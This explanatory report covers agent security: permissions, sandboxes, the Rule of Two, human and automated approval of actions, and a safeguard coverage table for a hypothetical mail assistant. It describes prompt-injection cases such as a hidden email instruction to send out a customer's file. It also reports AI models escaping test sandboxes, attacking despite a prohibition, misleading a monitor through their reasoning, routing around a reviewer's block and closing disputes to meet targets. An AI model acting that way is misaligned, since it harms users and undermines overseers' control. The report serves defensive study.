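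It is hard to know in advance which tools an agent won't need. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so someone can decide once what it may access, but an agent's work changes with every request, and the person making the request may know nothing about security. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with little access and borrow more for a limited time, at a price that rises with the power of what it borrows. The agent's owner limits how much it may ever borrow, and the organisation's security staff separately forbid dangerous combinations of access. They have not yet tested the idea. The Frontier Model Forum notes that access which expires after each task is inconvenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day. The mail assistant is an easier case than most, because a few kinds of enquiry probably make up most of its work and the firm can write fixed permissions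 for those.

### Anthropic's three designs

A permission limits one tool or account, while a sandbox sets a boundary around the environment where the agent's code runs. Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of three products, and chose each one based partly on how well the typical user can judge what the agent is about to do.

| | claude.ai, a chat product | Claude Code, for programmers | Claude Cowork, for office work |
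|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Sandbox on the user's machine | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What code inside it can reach | Files from the current session | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, approved network addresses | The folders the user has opened, approved network addresses |
| What it asks of the user | Nothing | Judging requests to go beyond the boundary | Choosing which folders to open |
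| What a failure can damage | The container | The project folder | The opened folders |

Claude.ai runs its code on Anthropic's servers in a container, an isolated space for running programs. The code can't damage the user's computer, but it also can't work on the files there.

Claude Code needs access to the user's files and command line to be of much use. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users soon tired of the questions and paid less attention to them. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which commands run without approval as long as they write only inside the project folder and don't use the network. Permission prompts fell by 84%, but this figure doesn't measure whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully or whether the agent does less harm.

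In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, the company wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". The current documentation is more cautious. There Anthropic calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary" and lists what it leaves out:

- It applies only to commands that Claude runs through the command line. Claude's own file and web tools, and its connectors to other services, run outside it.
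- It is off until the user or an administrator turns it on, and it doesn't work directly on Windows.
- Unless someone changes the settings, commands inside it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try to run it again outside, usually after a person or another model approves.

An administrator can tighten most of these settings, for instance by forbidding the second attempt. File and network limits also depend on each other. Without a network limit, an agent that an attacker controls could send out the user's keys. Without a file limit, it could gain network access by changing files that other programs rely on.

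Leaving connectors outside the sandbox matters more for the mail assistant than for a programming agent. The assistant's three tools read mail, look up customers and send replies, and none of them is a command-line program. Even if the firm ran the assistant's code in a flawless sandbox, the mail tool could still send any file to any address. Similarly, Cowork's virtual machine confines Claude to the opened folders only until the user adds connectors. A buyer of a sandboxed agent therefore needs to know which of its tools run inside the sandbox.

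Most Cowork users can't read computer commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement. In the original design, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine, but Claude still executes code inside it. The company says this reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses that code can reach.

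Isolation also limits the firm's own security monitoring. Many companies install software on employees' computers to detect intrusions, but it can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs of what Claude did there, but only afterwards, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring. So although the virtual machine limits what an attack can reach, the firm may take longer to notice one.

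### The lethal trifecta

A boundary tight enough to make the mail assistant harmless would also stop it from doing its job, because it needs to read customers' files and send replies. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes the risk of combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can plant instructions in the content that make the agent fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Any one of the three capabilities may be harmless alone, but a single connector can supply them all. An ordinary mail account, for example, stores private messages, receives mail from strangers and can send mail out.

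Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties requires a person's approval or another reliable check. Property [C] is broader than Willison's third capability because it also covers an agent that deletes or overwrites something without sending anything out.

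Suppose the firm chooses the [AB] configuration, so the assistant can still read strangers' mail and customers' files but can't act alone. The firm removes every tool that changes its records and has the assistant save its replies as drafts. An email then arrives with a hidden instruction to forward customer A's file to an outside address. The assistant may well obey and attach the file to a draft. But the file can't leave the firm until an employee sends the draft, and the employee can see that the address is unfamiliar and that nobody asked for the file.

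The drawback is that somebody has to read every reply. Meta also allows an [AB] agent to send mail by itself if it writes only to trusted recipients. If the firm put all its customers on the trusted list, a hidden instruction could make the agent send customer A's file to customer B, who may have planted the instruction. The firm would still need a rule specifying which files each recipient may receive.

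The other configurations let the assistant do less. With [BC], it reads only mail from senders the firm trusts, so enquiries from new customers go to staff. With [AC], it cannot access customer files, so it can answer only general questions, such as those about opening hours.

The rule applies to a whole session because whatever an agent has read stays in its prompt after it loses access to the source. Parkinson and colleagues build this into their pricing. If *φ* is the share of the three properties that a session has ever held, they multiply the price of further access by

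*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

which gives 1.5 after one property and 3 after two. At three the price would be infinite, and the software refuses the request outright. Meta is more permissive. It considers it safe for an agent to search the internet first, and then to read internal systems in the same session once its outside communication has been switched off for good. The pricing scheme would refuse that switch, since the session would have held all three properties, though never all at once. Meta's version lets more work through, but it relies on nobody switching communication back on.

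### Mistakes and harmless-looking changes

Meta writes that the Rule of Two is not sufficient against agent mistakes, hallucinations (statements the model makes up) or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. In the [BC] configuration, for example, every message comes from a trusted sender, so the assistant may read files and send mail without supervision. It can still attach the wrong file when a customer has a common surname. The design complies with the Rule of Two even if the assistant makes this mistake, invents a discount or closes disputes to meet a target.

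Willison largely welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) argued that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also relabelled the pairs "lower risk".

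The reply answers the objection by definition, but the firm still has to decide which systems are sensitive. Suppose the assistant can't see any customer files but can update the opening hours on the firm's website. A hostile email could make it announce there that the firm has closed down. The firm might count the assistant as [AC] because the website holds nothing secret, but on Ayzenberg's reading the website is a sensitive system, so the assistant has all three properties. The firm therefore has to ask what a stranger could do by changing each thing the assistant can change, as well as where the private data are.

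### Whether the boundary holds

OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models left a sealed test environment during security tests in July 2026. A capable agent can therefore get past a limit that looks absolute, so a firm can't assume that software restrictions will hold for every model.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's three July incidents had involved no escape, because the network was already open by mistake. The company then ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In those that used its sandbox software, it found no case of a model escaping the sandbox to reach outside resources. It also found several faulty configurations that models had used, though without compromising any outside system. In Anthropic's experience, configuration errors have been a more common problem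 than sandbox escapes. However, the monitors could have missed something, and a search of past runs can't show what a more capable model will be able to do.

An agent also has far more reason to look for a way out during a security test than when it answers mail. In an office, the more likely weakness is software that the firm or its supplier wrote. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation programs in its products have held up, while its own additions have failed. One was the proxy that let files out through an approved address. In three other cases, outsiders reported that Claude Code processed material from a downloaded project before it asked the user whether to trust the folder, so an attacker's code could run before any protection applied. Anthropic now waits for the user to agree before processing this material. It advises other developers to use established isolation software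 rather than write their own.

### Checking the boundary before each run

After the incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now follows a set of practices for security tests and has asked the outside organisations that test its less restricted models to commit to them:

1. By default, run the test in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, keep the access keys outside it, and verify this configuration before every evaluation.
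2. Let the model look for weaknesses first. It studies the configuration and then tries to get out, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It has orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
3. Confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible.
4. State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions and not as claims about the environment.
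5. Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

A check before the run can find an open internet connection, and an instruction not to use the internet helps if the check misses one. The instruction can't replace the check, because a model can disregard instructions, as Mythos 5 did when it carried out attacks despite an explicit prohibition. These practices are sensible responses to known faults, but nobody has yet measured how many escapes they prevent.

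The mail assistant's firm can do something similar on a smaller scale. Before each release, and after any change to the tools or settings, it can have the assistant try to open a second customer's file, write to an address that isn't allowed and delete a test record. All three attempts should fail. The assistant has to make them itself, because an employee's attempts may run under different permissions. In Claude Code, for example, commands that a user types usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the test commands.

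The firm should also check what happens when the sandbox fails to start. If a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, and an administrator has to change a setting to make it stop instead. An update could therefore disable a sandbox the firm had already tested, and the agent would carry on working as usual.

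## What approval by people and by automated reviewers covers

Permissions and sandboxes can't settle every action in advance. The mail assistant has to send some files to customers, and whether a particular file should go to a particular person depends on the case. Many firms therefore require approval for each such action. The approver may be a person who clicks "allow" or "deny", or an automated reviewer, which is a separate model that judges an agent's proposed action or its record of work and can block or flag it. Approval can stop any kind of failure, whatever its cause, but only if the information available to the approver reveals it.

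### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the mail assistant asks an employee for permission to send the file "Meyer contract" to a customer called Meyer. The request describes the action correctly, but it doesn't show that the firm has two customers with that surname and that the file belongs to the other one. It also doesn't show whether the assistant is responding to the customer's request or to a hidden instruction in the email, or that it has attached complete files to all its replies this week. The employee would need different information to catch each of these failures.

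| Property at stake | What the approver must see | What a permission prompt usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The effect of the action on the actual files and records | The command, from which an expert may work out the effect |
| Injection resistance | Where the instruction came from | Nothing |
| Confidentiality | Which data will go out, and whether the recipient is entitled to them | Sometimes the address |
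| Goal alignment | The agent's purpose, which may become apparent only over many actions | Nothing |

Approval prompts are most useful for judging effects, but even an effect can be hard to work out from a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that deletes a program's temporary build files and recompiles it. In one project the command deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. The command runs instructions stored in a separate file, so an approver who reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

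A system called Caper runs an agent's command before anyone approves it. Caper first saves the state of the agent's container, then runs the command there with the network switched off and records which files the command changes and which connections it attempts. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved state.

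The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command starts a tool that destroys a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. When the approving model received only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it also received the report of effects, these figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. Stricter instructions could not have reduced both errors like this, because a dangerous task and its twin have identical text.

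Caper works only for command-line actions whose effects stay inside the container, and the tests included no attacker who had adapted to it. Nobody can take back an email sent in a trial run, so the mail assistant's firm would have to hold each message and show the approver the recipient's customer number, the owner of the attached file and the passage containing the request.

### Approval fatigue

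Better prompts help only if people read them, and people who see too many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users refuse only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. A plan covers a whole task, while a permission prompt covers a single command, and developers can get dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

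This contrast suggests that people read plans and think about them, which helps them catch an agent that has misunderstood its goal. It doesn't prove that people catch more danger in plans. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

Tired users also switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of internal users at OpenAI let the company's agent run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let actions run without prompts, and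 in 31 the prompt didn't show enough information to judge the action.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code seem about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to rule out chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). The survey relies on self-reports and can't explain this association, but it gives companies little reason to expect that warning staff about incidents will be enough.

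An approver's confidence is also not a good sign that a check worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks, and the agent sometimes produced faults that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these faults were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. For example, a mail assistant should not treat an employee's approval of 50 attachments in a row as proof that the firm wants every attachment sent.

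### The study of 1,053 testers

Refusal rates don't measure how many dangerous commands people miss, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands were dangerous. To find out, Anthropic planted dangerous commands and counted how often people stopped them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

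The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so also requiring a tester's approval would have added very little.

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people and don't show any one person getting tired. Fatigue also can't fully explain the misses, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have been used to clicking "allow" in their ordinary work.

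The study's main weakness is that Anthropic, which makes the reviewer, also designed the comparison and published it to support making auto mode the default. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in these sessions, which matters because an approver has to let good actions through as well as stop bad ones. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

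The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Engineers whose own databases were at risk would probably look harder, so 13.6% may well understate how often people stop dangerous actions in their daily work. But those engineers would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the automated reviewer, which is possible but would be surprising, given how rarely real users refuse a prompt.

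People can do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people with no software background on a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven actions and took an average of about eight seconds per decision.

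Several differences could explain why these participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third described an action the user had not requested, so participants had reason to stay alert. In ordinary work, only one request in several hundred might be dangerous. Yan's result therefore supports asking people rarely and clearly, and Anthropic's is good evidence against relying on people to approve a stream of commands.

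Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

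### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many actions never reach its automated reviewer. Ordinary software allows read-only tools and narrow actions the user has permitted in advance. It also allows file edits inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect and reverse them. Shell commands, web requests, connectors to other services and changes outside the folder go to the reviewer.

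The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its own work, so the reviewer has to judge the agent's actions directly. Otherwise the agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion or that a system certainly belonged to the user.

Anthropic also removes tool results from the reviewer's input, since hostile text usually enters through them. If a web page tells the agent to send a password file to an outside address, the reviewer receives only the user's request and the agent's attempt to send the file. This protects the reviewer from the injection. The reviewer doesn't learn where the instruction came from, but sending the file conflicts with the user's request regardless of the source.

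Because the reviewer doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, it can't tell whether the agent looked up or made up the name of a job it cancels when the user never named that job. But in Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. The miss rate (the share of harmful actions that a check lets through) was lowest when the reviewer didn't see the user's messages either, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

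The review has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower check then uses the same material to reason step by step about whatever the filter flagged, which reduces these false alarms to 0.4%. It also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter caught. On one set of real overeager actions, the filter alone missed 6.6%, while the two stages together missed 17%.

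When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software refers the decision to the user. Before the agent reads tool results, a separate program scans them for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

### One reviewer, several miss rates

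The reviewer's performance depends heavily on the kind of failure. Anthropic tested the reviewer on several kinds itself and on others with two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs. Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested it on requests that left the target or the acceptable risk unclear, in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). The tests took place at different stages of the product's development.

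| Test | What the reviewer faced | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | 52 overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, synthetic cases | 1,000 attempts at exfiltration (moving data out to where it should not be) | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| Trajectory Labs | 720 injection attempts against the agent and its safeguards together | None |
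| Ji and colleagues | Harmful actions after ambiguous requests | 70% of those the reviewer checked, 81% of all |

The overeager actions are the most realistic test here, because the agent actually attempted them while trying to help. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. One user had told the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. The mail assistant's reviewer could make the same mistake by treating an employee's request to "please deal with the Meyer enquiry" as consent to close a dispute.

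Exfiltration is easier to catch, probably because sending secrets to an unfamiliar address conflicts with almost any request. The reviewer still needs enough context to identify an address as unfamiliar. Apollo Research found successful attacks during a two-week pilot, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, including whether a code repository is public or private. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the updated reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks than the overall drop in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, which also includes the attacks Apollo had shared.

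Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This result can't show how much the reviewer contributed, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks switched off. The benefit of a reviewer is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access, and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own reviewer, Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

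The result of zero successful attacks also has limits. The attacks were optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test amounts to 72 separate attacks, and zero successes in 72 can't rule out a success rate of up to about 4%, even for attacks of the same kind. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later got past auto mode in a small number of trials, using an attack that was not among the 72 scenarios. Willison (2026) agrees with the researcher that an agent that might attract attackers still needs a sandbox.

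The high miss rates in the study by Ji and colleagues come from deliberately difficult cases, so they don't contradict the 17% from real sessions. In the study, the reviewer also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it checked, compared with 0.4% on Anthropic's ordinary traffic. It erred often in both directions, as one would expect if the user's request didn't make clear whether an action was allowed. More precise requests might help more than a stricter reviewer.

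Their study also found that agents could bypass the reviewer without an attacker's involvement. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files to the same effect. The mail assistant's firm would have a similar gap if its reviewer checked outgoing emails but not documents saved to a folder that customers can open.

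OpenAI's Auto-review also misses some kinds of failure more often than others. Trębacz and colleagues report that it missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager cases but only 0.7% of synthetic injection cases. It checks only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox and approves about 99% of them. Trębacz and colleagues caution that it doesn't protect against scheming, because a model that hides its aim could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

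### Reviewers replayed on the 2026 incidents

None of these reviewers was running when Claude models entered real systems during the 2026 security tests. Anthropic later replayed the records of three incidents to find out which reviewers would have caught them. The reviewers it tested included auto mode and an offline monitor. The monitor reads the model's reasoning, which auto mode does not, but it examines a finished record, so it can raise an alarm but can't prevent the action.

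| Reviewer | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | Not reported | Flagged nothing |

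Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the offline monitor to classify the attack as harmless and permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. The model was not necessarily trying to deceive anyone, but a monitor that relies on an agent's account of the situation can repeat the agent's mistake.

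The internal research model's incident shows why firms should not simply discard the reasoning. The model wrote in its reasoning that it had caused real harm, and the monitor flagged the incident only because of that passage. The actions alone looked much like an ordinary security exercise. Auto mode, which never reads the reasoning, denied only 7% of them, perhaps because its instructions allow such exercises. The two incidents support using separate checks, one that reads only the actions and one that also reads the reasoning, and investigating when either raises an alarm.

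Denying an action doesn't always stop an agent from trying again. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 usually stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would broadly have stopped Mythos 5, but did not test enough to know how often the model might have found a way through. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. For example, an employee who refuses to let the mail assistant email a file should also be able to forbid it from sharing the file by other means.

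Anthropic also replayed the three runs through the classifiers that keep users from using Claude for cyberattacks. The classifiers would have stopped all three almost immediately, because the task was described as an attack exercise. They would stop legitimate security tests for the same reason, so Anthropic doesn't use them there. Another monitor, built after the incidents, reliably caught the behaviour, but success on the cases that prompted its design is only weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

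### When to use a person, a reviewer or both

An automated reviewer suits actions that are too frequent for a person to keep reading, provided the record contains the information needed to judge them. For the mail assistant, it could judge whether the wording of each outgoing message fits the customer's request, while ordinary software compares the customer numbers. A miss rate of several per cent may be tolerable for misplaced sentences, but not for actions that could ruin a customer or the firm. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

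Human approval is most useful for a few decisions that depend on facts outside the record. For example, if the agent is asked to send a contract to a customer's new accountant, an employee can check the request by telephone. The firm's staff should also approve the plan for a large job, such as changing 400 renewal dates, before it starts, because people seem to read plans more critically than single commands.

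For rare and severe actions, the firm can require approval from the automated reviewer and then from a person. But much of the protection can be lost if the reviewer's objection reaches the person as just one more question. In Yan's study, one group saw only the actions that a model had declined to allow automatically, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The group approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules and later approved most of the unrequested actions that came up.

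For that reason, some refusals should be final. Auto mode, for example, never approves sending secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The mail assistant's firm could apply the same rule to bulk exports of customer files. An employee with a good reason for an export would then have to do it separately, which takes more thought than clicking "allow".

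The firm must also decide what happens when nobody answers. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). That may be fast enough to interrupt a long attack, but sending an email takes only a second. The mail assistant should hold any message that needs approval until someone approves it, even if the customer has to wait until Monday.

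Approving actions one at a time works least well against an assistant that pursues the wrong goal in small steps. If it closes disputes to keep the number of open enquiries low, each closure may look reasonable to an employee or automated reviewer who sees only that case. To notice the pattern, someone would have to compare a week of closed enquiries with what the customers wrote afterwards.

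## How to draw up and test a coverage table

A firm can give its mail assistant a filter on incoming messages, narrow permissions and an approval step and still not know which failures get past all three. A coverage table shows these gaps. Each row is a safeguard, each column is one of the four properties, and each cell records what the safeguard does for that property and how the firm knows.

### From harms to cells

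A firm that starts from its safeguards tends to list only the failures it bought them to stop, so the work starts with harms.

1. List the harms that matter. For the mail assistant, these include a file in a stranger's hands, a wrong expiry date, a dispute closed without an answer and deleted correspondence.
2. Name every property whose failure could cause each harm. A failure of any of the four can put a file in a stranger's hands. A wrong date can come from a misread contract (competence) or from a false claim in an email (injection resistance).
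3. Enter each safeguard as the firm has set it up. "Sandbox" is too vague to mark, because its effect depends on which of the assistant's tools run inside it.
4. Mark what the safeguard does in each cell. It can make the failure less likely, limit the damage, reveal the failure afterwards, do nothing or make things worse.
5. Add the evidence, which may be a test, the design of the software or only somebody's judgement.

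A software block on outgoing email can need different marks in different columns. If the assistant picks the wrong customer's file and the block stops the email, the assistant has still made the mistake, so in the competence column the block counts as limiting damage. But nobody outside has received the file, so in the confidentiality column it counts as making a failure less likely.

### The table for the mail assistant

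In the table below, T means somebody has tested the effect on a comparable agent. D means the effect follows from the software's design if the firm configures the software correctly. J means the entry rests on judgement. The last column lists the tests behind each T.

| Safeguard | Competence | Injection resistance | Confidentiality | Goal alignment | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer numbers in the request; freedom to ask or hand over | Less likely (T) | Nothing (D) | Less likely, for mix-ups (J) | Less likely (T) | HiL-Bench; reruns of Mythos 5 |
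| Limits written in the prompt | Nothing (J) | Less likely, slightly (T) | Less likely, in part (T) | Less likely; worse in one test (T) | AgentPI; *ToolMinimize*; *Reward Hacking* |
| Software check of each file against its recipient | Limits damage, files only (D) | Limits damage, files only (D) | Less likely, files only (D) | Limits damage, files only (D) | None |
| Delay before sending; tested backups | Limits damage, if noticed (D) | Limits damage, if noticed (D) | Less likely, if someone cancels in time (D) | Limits damage, if noticed (D) | None |
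| Release in stages | Limits damage at first (D) | Limits damage at first (D) | Limits damage at first (D) | Limits damage at first (D) | None |
| Filter on incoming mail | Nothing (D) | Less likely, for familiar attacks (T) | Less likely, for the same attacks (J) | Nothing (D) | Choi and colleagues |
| Model trained to resist injection | Nothing (J) | Less likely; worse for false claims of authority in one model (T) | Less likely, for planted orders (J) | Nothing (J) | Kurakin and colleagues; Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian |
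| Plan that emails can't change | Worse: fewer tasks completed (T) | Less likely (T) | Less likely, for planted orders (T) | Nothing (D) | Narisetty and colleagues; Choi and colleagues |
| Only the fields an enquiry needs | Limits damage; can cause errors (J) | Limits damage (D) | Limits damage (D) | Limits damage (D) | None |
| Passwords and keys kept outside | Limits damage (D) | Limits damage (D) | Less likely, for keys only (D) | Limits damage (D) | None |
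| Separate memory for each customer | Nothing (D) | Limits damage (D) | Less likely (T) | Nothing (D) | MemLeak |
| Labels on data, checked before sending | Limits leaks (D); fewer tasks completed (T) | Limits damage (T) | Less likely (T for attacks, D for slips) | Limits leaks (D) | Costa and colleagues |
| List of approved addresses | Limits leaks to strangers (D) | Limits leaks to strangers (D) | Less likely, for strangers only (D) | Limits leaks to strangers (D) | None |
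| One file per enquiry; no delete tool | Limits damage (D) | Limits damage (D) | Limits damage (D) | Limits damage (D) | None |
| Sandbox around its code, mail tools outside | Nothing (D) | Nothing (D) | Nothing (D) | Nothing (D) | None |
| Model trained on reasons for good conduct | Nothing (J) | Less likely, for plainly harmful orders (J) | Nothing (J) | Less likely (T) | Kutasov and colleagues |
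| Staff approve each email | Limits damage, seldom (J) | Limits damage, seldom (J) | Less likely, slightly (J) | Limits damage, single steps (T) | Yan |
| Automated reviewer | Limits damage, if the record shows the error (J) | Limits damage (T) | Less likely (T) | Limits damage, single steps (T) | Tests of auto mode and Auto-review |
| Log that staff check weekly | Reveals (J) | Reveals, if it records sources (J) | Reveals; worse, as a second copy of the data (D) | Reveals patterns (J) | None |

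Tests before release have no row because they supply the evidence for the other rows.

Competence is the weakest column because only one safeguard makes mistakes less likely, a request that contains the customer number and lets the assistant ask questions or hand the case over. Goal alignment is only slightly stronger. Three safeguards make misaligned goals less likely, but one of them, the model's training, is outside the firm's control. If the firm worries that the assistant will close disputes to meet a target, the surest remedy is to remove the tool that closes them.

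The sandbox row shows why a firm can't copy someone else's table. For a programming agent whose commands all run inside the sandbox, the same row would read "limits damage" four times.

Adding up the marks in a row or column would be misleading. Five safeguards that limit leaks don't help with a wrong expiry date, and one rule that always holds may protect better than several that sometimes work.

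### What a log can reveal

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies issued guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, the guidance warns that a manipulated agent still acts under its own trusted identity, so its log may look legitimate, which may delay detection. The mail assistant's log would show only a successful, authorised call.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) warns that without a trace of how the agent reached its decision, injection and harmful mistakes are hard to tell apart afterwards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says a useful log entry should record the instruction behind each call, the authority for it, the tool's input and output, the rule that allowed the call, and links to the earlier data it drew on. Those links take the most effort to record. A sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026)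 ties each call to a session, a plan and a permission, so an investigator could find which calls used a given permission after the plan had changed.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of how to reconstruct agents' actions, describes a simple check that software can run with such entries. The software looks for the target of an action, such as an account number, in the user's request and then in every outside record the agent had read before acting. If the mail assistant sent a file to an address that appears only in the body of a stranger's email, that email is a strong lead. The match shows where the agent could have found the address, but it can't prove that the email caused the action.

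*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends recording the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Such a record can help, but Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor in the 2026 incidents, so the firm should keep the text the assistant read alongside its explanation of what it did.

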